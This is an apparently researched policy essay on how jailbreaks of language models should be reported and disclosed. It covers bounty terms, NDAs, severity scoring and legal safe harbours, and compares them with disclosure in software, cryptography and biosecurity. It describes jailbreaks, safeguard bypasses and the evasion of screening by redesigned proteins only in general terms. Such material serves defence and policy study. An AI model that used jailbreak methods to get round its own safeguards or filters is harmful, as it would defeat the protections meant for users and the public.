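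The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read the report at Anthropic's request but said the company wasn't paying her. She told The Atlantic that the researchers had asked for help finding and repairing bugs, and that the model was working as intended (quoted in Willison, 2026).

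Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the same announcement, Anthropic launched a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model.

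Under the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe for Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, warn other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. They believe this programme is much more open than the biological one mainly because of outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk. The programme's timing fits their explanation, but the subject matter could also have played a part. Details of a cyber jailbreak may help people defend software, whereas instructions for a biological weapon have few defensive uses.

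One programme pays researchers up to $35,000 for a biological jailbreak but requires them to keep it confidential. The other pays nothing for a cyber jailbreak but leaves them free to publish.

### A shared scale for severity

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic then published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score four things:

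- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total determines a provisional level, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, for example. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

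Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because ordinary scanning tools already detect the flaw. The Amazon finding should therefore rate very low if Anthropic is right about what weaker models could do. This means the scale Anthropic drafted favours its own account of the dispute, which is a good reason to have outsiders apply it.

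Publication can also raise a jailbreak's score, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, while a public one gets full marks. The difference reflects danger, since more people can use a public jailbreak. But if developers respond fastest to the highest scores, researchers who report quietly may wait longer for a fix than those who post their jailbreaks online. Developers could avoid rewarding public release by also scoring each confidential jailbreak as if it had leaked, and using that score to set the repair deadline.

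### When no complete fix exists

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons why Google doubts that a reward programme suits jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, which makes its effect on other users hard to judge. Google pays whoever reports a flaw first, but it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so a complete fix may be impossible.

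Google has since added that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons. They could label an answer unsafe, but they had no way to explain how the jailbreak worked and received no acknowledgement. They also dispute that fixes must take so long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

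The Fable 5 episode gives both sides some support. Anthropic blocked a reported technique within three weeks, so a report can be useful even when nobody can fix the general problem. But the technique was narrow, the fix inconvenienced legitimate users, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Google's difficulty with duplicates is a reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but Google could still offer a form on which researchers can describe their method.

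Google leaves researchers freer to publish. It says of its reward programme that "we buy bugs, not silence", though it asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish flaws they have reported through it.

The lack of a complete fix is also the best argument for long-lasting confidentiality. If an embargo ends when the developer has blocked only the versions of a jailbreak it knows about, publishing the method may help attackers find a new variant or use the original on a model whose developer never heard about it. Anthropic's NDA also protects its test questions and details of its safeguards, which stay sensitive after the company blocks a particular jailbreak.

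Some independent evaluators accept part of this argument. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated in August 2026, generally limits the delay before publication to 60 days after the developer hears about a serious vulnerability in a public system. But Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when nobody can patch the flaw, and may keep some attack prompts private to test later whether a fix works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would likewise let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers.

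The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about whether researchers can describe a jailbreak in general terms once the developer has had time to act. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* is an example of how this could work. 0DIN collects reports of jailbreaks and publishes short notices that give the type of trick and its severity. Even a short notice can reveal too much when the trick is simple, as the poetry jailbreak showed. Figures on how many jailbreak reports a company received and how quickly it fixed the problems would help attackers much less, so the lack of a complete fix is a weak reason to keep those figures secret.

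Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have said that bounties for jailbreaks could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But they advise developers to establish mature security and disclosure processes first, because developers without them may mishandle the reports, as Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*.

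### Legal protection for researchers

Testing whether a model gives harmful answers often breaks its developer's terms of use. The developer could close the researcher's account or take legal action, and publishing a paper makes the researcher easy to identify. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test models in good faith and follow agreed rules. OpenAI's bug bounty terms from that year already gave some protection to research on its models' behaviour, although the company didn't pay for the findings.

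Longpre returned to the problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written with a larger group that included security specialists and lawyers. They named the lack of legal protection as one of three obstacles to outside testing, along with a weak culture of reporting flaws and too few places to report them. They proposed that researchers submit standardised reports and give developers a chance to act before publication, that developers protect researchers who do so, and that a centre pass reports to every affected company. Longpre said in Myers' *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the framework had to become common practice.

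Companies' promises of legal protection for researchers have become more common but are uneven. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of those that didn't. Such a clause may still not protect someone who studies jailbreaks. In its public security bounty, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who comply with the policy, but the policy excludes jailbreaks from its scope, and Anthropic alone decides who has acted in good faith. A researcher who emails a jailbreak to the company, as the policy suggests, can't be sure that the promise applies.

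*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten US state bills on advanced AI and finds that none includes a safe harbour for security research that uses AI. The bills don't forbid such research, because they regulate developers rather than researchers.

Some evaluators now use their own policies to encourage developers to offer researchers safe harbours. Transluce may publish without advance notice if a developer doesn't offer a safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. The developer could then lose its chance to prepare a fix before publication.

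In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a first step towards the centre that Longpre and colleagues had proposed. The open-source tool turns a description of a flaw into a single report for everyone who needs to see it (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive these reports. Reports can go to the software coordination centre on which such proposals are modelled, where specialists review each one and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). FLARE-AI could solve the problem of warning several companies at once, but it can't release anyone from an NDA they have already signed.

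### Whether the terms change what researchers publish

Most of the evidence that these terms affect research is testimony. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who was interested in OpenAI's biological bounty but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". They also report that many people who find jailbreaks post them on social media instead of signing an NDA. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that nobody outside OpenAI can tell which reports it accepts or why. These accounts show that the terms annoy some researchers and put off others, but not how many are affected or whether they would otherwise have written papers.

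The study by Piao and colleagues is the best measurement of the terms of these programmes, but it didn't measure how those terms affect papers. It found that companies tended to address AI flaws in their policies after academics had studied them, so the policies probably didn't prompt that research. Most companies that mention jailbreaks exclude them from their programmes, yet jailbreak papers are plentiful, because researchers don't need a bounty to publish.

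NDAs could have a stronger effect on which findings reach the public, but counting secret jailbreaks would exaggerate it. Suppose that without a bounty, researchers would find and publish eight universal jailbreaks. A bounty with an NDA leads them to report three of those privately instead, and attracts new testers who find another 12. The developer has 15 secret reports, but the public has lost only three findings, because nobody would have found the other 12 without the bounty. No developer has published the figures needed to do this calculation for a real programme.

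The terms probably also influence who does the work. OpenAI and Anthropic choose whom to admit, and OpenAI asks about experience and affiliation, which favours established testers. An NDA is also a greater drawback for academics than for professional testers, because academics need publications to advance their careers. Professionals therefore probably do more of the confidential work and academics more of the published work, but nobody has measured this. Organisations such as Transluce do both kinds of work, and Transluce accepts that an NDA signed in return for special access may override its disclosure policy.

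Bounties direct paid testing towards particular models and dangers. After 27 July 2026, OpenAI's biological bounty covered only GPT-5.6, while xAI and Meta paid nothing for jailbreaks of their models. Published research often concentrates on older models. For example, most of the attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt focused on them. Researchers may therefore have published least about the newest models with the strongest safeguards. NDAs could be partly responsible, but so could the time it takes to publish a paper and the convenience of testing a familiar model.

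Researchers could start to separate these explanations by comparing how many accepted reports from each of Anthropic's two programmes lead to a public paper or article, and how long that takes. A large difference would not be enough to show that the NDA caused it, because the programmes also differ in pay and in how dangerous the details are. Anthropic could run a better test by keeping the biological programme's rewards but letting participants describe fixed jailbreaks in general terms, then comparing publications and the number of applicants before and after the change.

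## What software, cryptography and biology show

Nobody has yet compared jailbreak research before and after a change in publication rules. Economists have made similar comparisons for ordinary software, where databases record when a flaw became public, when the vendor patched it and when attackers used it. There are fewer figures for cryptography and biology, but researchers in both fields have had to decide what to publish about dangers that could not be fixed quickly.

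### How software disclosure got its deadlines

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now called CERT/CC. The centre receives reports of software flaws, passes them to the affected vendors and publishes advisories. It is most useful when one flaw affects many companies, since a lone researcher may not know whom to contact or may get no reply.

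In its early years CERT/CC usually published nothing about a flaw until a fix existed, and researchers complained that some vendors left flaws unrepaired for years. From 1993 many of these researchers posted full details on Bugtraq, a public mailing list. Coordinated disclosure grew out of this dispute. It set a deadline so that vendors could not delay publication indefinitely, and in 2000 CERT/CC adopted a default of 45 days.

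Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team gives vendors 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If a vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes on day 90, whether or not users have any protection. The report therefore appears on day 50 if the vendor releases a fix on day 20, and on day 119 if it releases one on day 89.

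A fix for a chip's driver software protects nobody until phone makers add it to their own products and users install the update. To speed up this process, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Google's Project Zero says publicly that it has done so. The team's *Reporting Transparency* page lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. One entry records a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Attackers learn very little from this, but Apple's customers know that the company has been told about a flaw and faces a deadline.

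### Does disclosure speed up patches?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The 137% refers to the rate of patching, so if vendors patched 1% of the remaining private flaws on a typical day, they would patch about 2.4% of the remaining public ones. The later journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, also concluded that disclosure accelerates patches.

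Vendors fixed severe flaws faster than less severe ones, and open-source projects were quicker than companies with closed code. Vendors responded faster when CERT/CC was involved. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC had better contacts and added useful analysis. It may also have handled flaws that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway.

The effect of disclosure is hard to measure, mainly because people choose which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzes data that the original researchers shared on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. The blog explains that people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors dealt with those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that private disclosure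 made patches take 35% longer, or 63% longer in a revised model.

That conclusion appears to rest on a backwards reading of the first model. The model estimates how fast patches arrive, so a positive coefficient means an earlier patch, and the blog's average for private disclosure is positive. For a flaw of average severity, the published coefficients imply that privately disclosed flaws got patches at 2.8 times the rate of publicly disclosed ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. This is weak evidence for either side, because the result changes direction within three years and the model explains little of the variation. Arora and colleagues' finding is still the best available, but it describes vendors of more than 20 years ago.

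Whether to publish a flaw at once depends on how likely attackers are to know about it already, even when publication makes the patch much faster. Suppose a vendor would take 90 days to patch a privately reported flaw and, applying the 29-day difference, 61 days to patch a public one. Full disclosure exposes users for about 61 days. Private disclosure exposes them for 90 days if attackers already know about the flaw and for none if they don't. Publishing at once therefore reduces expected exposure only if the chance that attackers already know exceeds 61/90, or about 68%. A private report with a firm deadline is meant to get some of the speed without the exposure.

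### Does disclosure draw attacks?

Nandkumar, Arora and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, sorted flaws into secret ones, published ones without a patch, and published ones with a patch. They counted attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to record intruders. On average, published flaws with a patch attracted the most attacks.

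Attacks fell after a vendor patched a publicly known flaw, although they later crept up again. When a vendor patched an unpublished flaw, attacks jumped and then slowly declined. The jump occurred partly because attackers can compare the old program with the new one to find what changed, and many users install updates late.

Honeypots show what attackers try on decoy systems, but attackers may treat real companies differently. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) instead uses data from real firms' intrusion detection systems, which raise an alert when network traffic resembles a known attack. It compares flaws that became public through full disclosure with flaws whose finders had limited disclosure at first. According to Mitra and Ransbotham's summary for LSE Business Review, the data consisted of 2.4 billion alerts from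 960 firms. The alerts dated from 2006 and 2007, according to a Temple University class summary, and the researchers used three statistical models to check different parts of the result.

Among the 960 firms studied, full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more firms. The total number of attacks stayed about the same because attacks also ended sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra think attackers gave up earlier because publicity had made defenders install protection faster, so they decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their earlier analysis of the same firms, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found that immediate disclosure slightly reduced the total. Any effect on volume is probably small, since the reduction disappeared in the later analysis.

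Full disclosure had a larger effect on attacks when people reported many flaws at once, a finding that has become more relevant since. The researchers suspect that attackers take advantage of defenders who are already busy.

*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) compares flaws reported through paid markets with other flaws. In these markets, companies buy flaws from researchers, tell the vendor and protect their own subscribers in the meantime. Of the 13,249 flaws studied, 345 came through such a market. Attackers were just as likely to exploit these eventually, but they took longer to start, and the flaws produced fewer alerts. The comparison is biased because some of the other flaws came to light only when attackers were already using them. Ransbotham and colleagues also note that protecting subscribers can reveal a flaw, because attackers can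 study a detection system's signature and work out which flaw it guards against.

All three alert studies share some limits. An alert records an attempted attack, which may have failed. Detection systems also miss attacks for which they have no signature, and only 361 of the 13,249 flaws have a listed signature. Firms that pay for monitoring may be better protected than most.

A more serious limit for the question of attack code is that these studies compare who hears about a flaw and when. They don't compare a paper that includes a working exploit with the same paper without it. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) treats disclosure and automated exploitation as separate stages, with disclosure in the middle of a flaw's life and automated exploitation at the end. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports an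 industry analysis that did look at exploit code. It found that the timing of exploit code could favour either side, and that attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of the 15 months studied. This analysis also concerns timing, so research on software offers little direct support for the claim that withholding code reduces attacks.

### Time to fix and time to attack in 2026

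AI agents can now build exploits in tests, so the old figures might be obsolete. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (November 2026) checked this against public records. The main catalogue of software flaws gained 89,749 entries between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share that graders rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

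The time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. Lbath and colleagues measured it using the US government's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Among flaws added to this list within 90 days of entering the general catalogue of flaws, the median delay between the two was two to five days in every year since 2022. Between 24% and 30% were added on or before the day they entered the catalogue, again with no trend. These figures cover only flaws that attackers used and officials noticed quickly, and a typical flaw may never be attacked.

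The security company Mandiant, whose figures Lbath and colleagues also report, measures the time from a patch's release to the first observed attack. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, and to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks typically began before the patch. Most of this drop came before language models were finding flaws in real software.

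Repairs have not sped up much either. In 1,417 cases from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws and gives vendors 120 days to fix them, the median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, though it covers only 28 fixed cases. Flaws in Google's Chrome browser were fixed faster, with medians of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026, and 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder.

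Whether a flaw gets fixed varies with how it is reported. Outside maintainers had fixed 5% of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent them directly, and 25% of the 1,871 that a firm had reviewed first. Vendors fixed 93% of Project Zero's 376 reports from 2019 to 2021. The programmes' reports differ in severity and age, so the gap can't all be attributed to careful selection, but a developer that receives thousands of unsorted jailbreaks may face the same backlog.

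Lbath and colleagues suggest two explanations for the unchanged delays. Defenders may have kept up with a much larger number of flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale in ways that the records capture. In demonstrations, building an exploit from a public patch took hours, so the delay could shrink quickly if attackers adopted the same methods.

### What faster attacks would do to embargoes

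Embargoes assume that nobody else will find the flaw before it is fixed. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of secret flaws each year. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is *r* and the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance during an embargo of *T* days is

$$R = 1-(1-r)^{T/365}$$

The first row of the table uses the published estimate, and the others show what would happen if AI made rediscovery more common.

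| Yearly chance of rediscovery | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo | 120-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 25% | 2.3% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 15.7% | 20.4% |

At the old rediscovery rate, extending an embargo by a month or two adds very little risk. At a rate of 50%, a 90-day embargo fails about one time in six. But cutting it to 30 days would not help users if vendors still took about 100 days to produce a fix, because publication would leave everyone exposed for about 70 days. More frequent rediscovery is a reason to shorten embargoes, but only to the time vendors need to produce a fix.

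Different people are already finding the same flaws independently. In one case that became known in October 2026, three parties had reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public, because they reason that others can find it the same way. In November 2026, Project Zero was still giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. Both policies can make sense, since Linux developers can discuss and fix a bug in the open, while a company with closed code and hundreds of millions of customers needs time to test a fix.

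Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix before publishing its report. This delay helps users only if attackers can't work out the flaw from the fix. If an AI agent can do that in hours, users are at risk until they install the update, even if the researcher withholds the details. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that in large organisations a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Automatic updates protect these users better than a longer embargo on the details.

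### Cryptography and the request to read papers first

In the 1970s American university researchers began publishing strong ciphers, which worried the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing such work might violate arms-export rules. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests.

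The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought a compromise. In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group, convened by the American Council on Education, recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented and published his case against any restraint.

A voluntary request can be hard to refuse when it comes from a customer. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper to the NSA describing two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Within about two years, the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir showed how to break Khafre. If the paper had stayed secret, Xerox's customers might have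 relied on a cipher with a flaw that outsiders could find.

Biham and Shamir used a general method called differential cryptanalysis, which they published around 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that his colleagues had known the method since 1974. They had used it to strengthen the US Data Encryption Standard, then kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Users of the standard were protected throughout, but designers of other ciphers didn't know to guard against the method, and several of their designs were broken once it became public. The secret lasted so long because few people could have found such an attack in 1974.

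### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 may be easier to rediscover. The companies said in a joint statement that each had made its discovery separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and restricted access to the findings. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer US standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

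Outsiders have had to take most of this on trust. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, considered the discovery new and valid. According to Bloomingbit (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but Bitcoin's price still fell sharply. A warning without details can do damage when people can't tell whether it applies to them. This warning also gave people a reason to act, and both companies brought forward their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

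Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In 1981 the agency had wanted to see papers before publication, whereas this request was to restrict the research itself. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, but they said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

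The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies made discoveries separately, which supports her argument, although they have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. A pause would also stop the work of the people most likely to tell defenders what needs replacing.

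The best reason for a short pause is that the repair already exists but takes time to install. Lbath and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are about eight months behind the best closed models on security benchmarks. If the lag is similar in cryptography, other people could have comparable tools by the summer of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have switched by then, but many other organisations will not have.

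### Influenza papers without their methods

Biologists had a similar dispute over far more dangerous research. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to spread this way, so that health officials could watch for it.

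In December 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Officials were to share those details with scientists who needed them. The following month, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to this kind of work, which lasted about a year.

The plan failed partly because nobody had a working system for gated access. Officials would have had to decide which scientists in which countries could see the methods, and laws on export controls and public records were obstacles. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March 2012 the US board reviewed revised papers and reversed its position, supporting publication of Kawaoka's unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to six. Both appeared in full that year, Fouchier's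 after the Dutch government required him to obtain an export licence.

The case for withholding the bird flu methods was strong by the standards of software. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that scientists struggle to make vaccines for some viruses, which removes one of the main ways publication could help defenders. Repeating the work also takes a specialised laboratory and trained staff, so withholding the methods would slow most people down. But laboratories that monitor bird flu needed to know which changes in the virus to look for.

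The dispute changed which research went ahead more than it changed what the papers contained. From 2014 until late 2017, the US government paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza and certain other viruses more dangerous. Funders can intervene earlier than journals. By the time a journal receives a finished paper, many people may already know the result, and researchers have already taken any risk of a laboratory accident.

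### DNA orders that screening missed

A more recent study shows gated access working, at least so far. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for the sequences of known toxins and dangerous viruses. In October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software often failed to recognise them. They generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins on a computer but made none of them in a laboratory.

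Redesigning a sequence to get past screening is much like rephrasing a jailbreak to get past a machine-learning filter, because the harmful function may survive the change in wording. The Microsoft-led team followed an approach from software security. It told government officials and the screening companies in confidence, helped write patches, and published only after the patches were in use. The updated tools caught about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their harmful function.

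*Science* published the paper, but researchers who want some of its data and code must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent organisation that checks who they are and why they need the material. More sensitive files require closer vetting. The organisation also received money to run the system long term, which addresses a weakness of arrangements that depend on one author replying to email.

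Restricting access to the withheld files suits this case because few people need them. Screening companies already have them, and other readers can follow the argument without them. The restriction can't prevent skilled people from repeating the work, since the researchers used openly available design tools. The 3% that screening still misses matters more than a similar miss rate would for most jailbreaks, because one dangerous order could be enough. But an attacker would still have to make and use the protein, and the computer predictions don't show that any particular variant would work.

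### A master key with no cheap remedy

Matt Blaze of AT&T, who worked out how to derive a master key from an ordinary one, had no patch to wait for. To fix the flaw, the offices, apartment blocks and hotels that used master keys would have had to give up that convenience and pay for new locks.

After Blaze's paper was publicized in 2003, people in the trade told him that some locksmiths had known the method for years. Secrecy had done more to keep it from building owners than from people who knew locks. Publication let hotels and universities decide whether their master keys were worth the risk, but it also taught the method to people who would never have discovered it themselves.

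### Where machine learning fits

The table compares these fields with attacks on language models. "Rebuilding" means reproducing a result after reading a paper that withholds some details.

| Field | Repair | Rebuilding | Possible harm | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Usually a patch, often in about three months | Fairly cheap, and a patch gives clues | Minor to very serious | Vendors control updates |
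| Cryptography | Replacement takes years | Hard without the central idea | Very wide, and includes data already copied | Standards bodies and many separate operators |
| H5N1 influenza | Slow and uncertain | Needs a specialised laboratory | Possibly a pandemic | Laboratories, funders and governments |
| DNA-order screening | Software update, with some misses | Moderate for specialists | Possibly many deaths | DNA companies |
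| Master-key locks | Replace the locks | Very cheap | Theft or assault in one building at a time | Building owners |
| Hosted language models | Filters can change for everyone at once, but the weakness remains | Cheap if the prompts are public | Depends on what the model can do | The developer |
| Downloadable language models | New version, with old copies still in use | Cheap if the prompts are public | Depends on what the model can do | Nobody, once people have copies |

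Hosted models are most like DNA-order screening, because in both cases an attacker has to go through a small number of companies. Private reports, confidential test data and an agreed publication date should therefore work well for hosted models too. An embargo can also be shorter than in software, because users have nothing to install.

The comparison with software fails after patching, because a filter seldom removes the underlying weakness. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites an argument by the security researcher Ross Anderson that a large number of rare flaws favours attackers, who need only one while the defender has to find them all. This argument fits jailbreaks even better than software. Attacks ended sooner under full disclosure in Mitra and Ransbotham's data, but that probably depended on fixes that worked, so the result is poor support for publishing a jailbreak at once.

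Downloadable models are more like master-key locks, because whoever holds a copy decides whether to replace it. Companies that build products on such a model are like phone makers waiting for a driver fix, so they would benefit from early notice like Project Zero's. An embargo can protect these companies' customers, but attackers who run their own copy have no reason to update.

Deadlines can also work for both kinds of model, because they don't depend on a complete repair. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that vendors respond faster to flaws the public knows about, and Project Zero applies some of that pressure without revealing the flaw. Its approach would be easy to copy with a public list of jailbreak reports that gives the developer's name, the date and a deadline but no method. Such a list would have shown whether anyone at xAI acted on Barton-Cooper's email. Developers could also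 be required to say on the deadline whether they had fixed the problem, reduced it or left it alone.

Biology is the better guide when a jailbreak would help someone build a weapon capable of mass killing. The likely harm resembles that of the influenza work, although the developer can respond as quickly as to any other jailbreak. The case for permanently withholding working prompts and harmful answers is strong here, because few defenders outside the company need them. The influenza researchers, unlike the protein-screening team, had no independent body that could vet people from several countries. The H5N1 dispute suggests setting up such a body, and gated access, before an urgent case arises.
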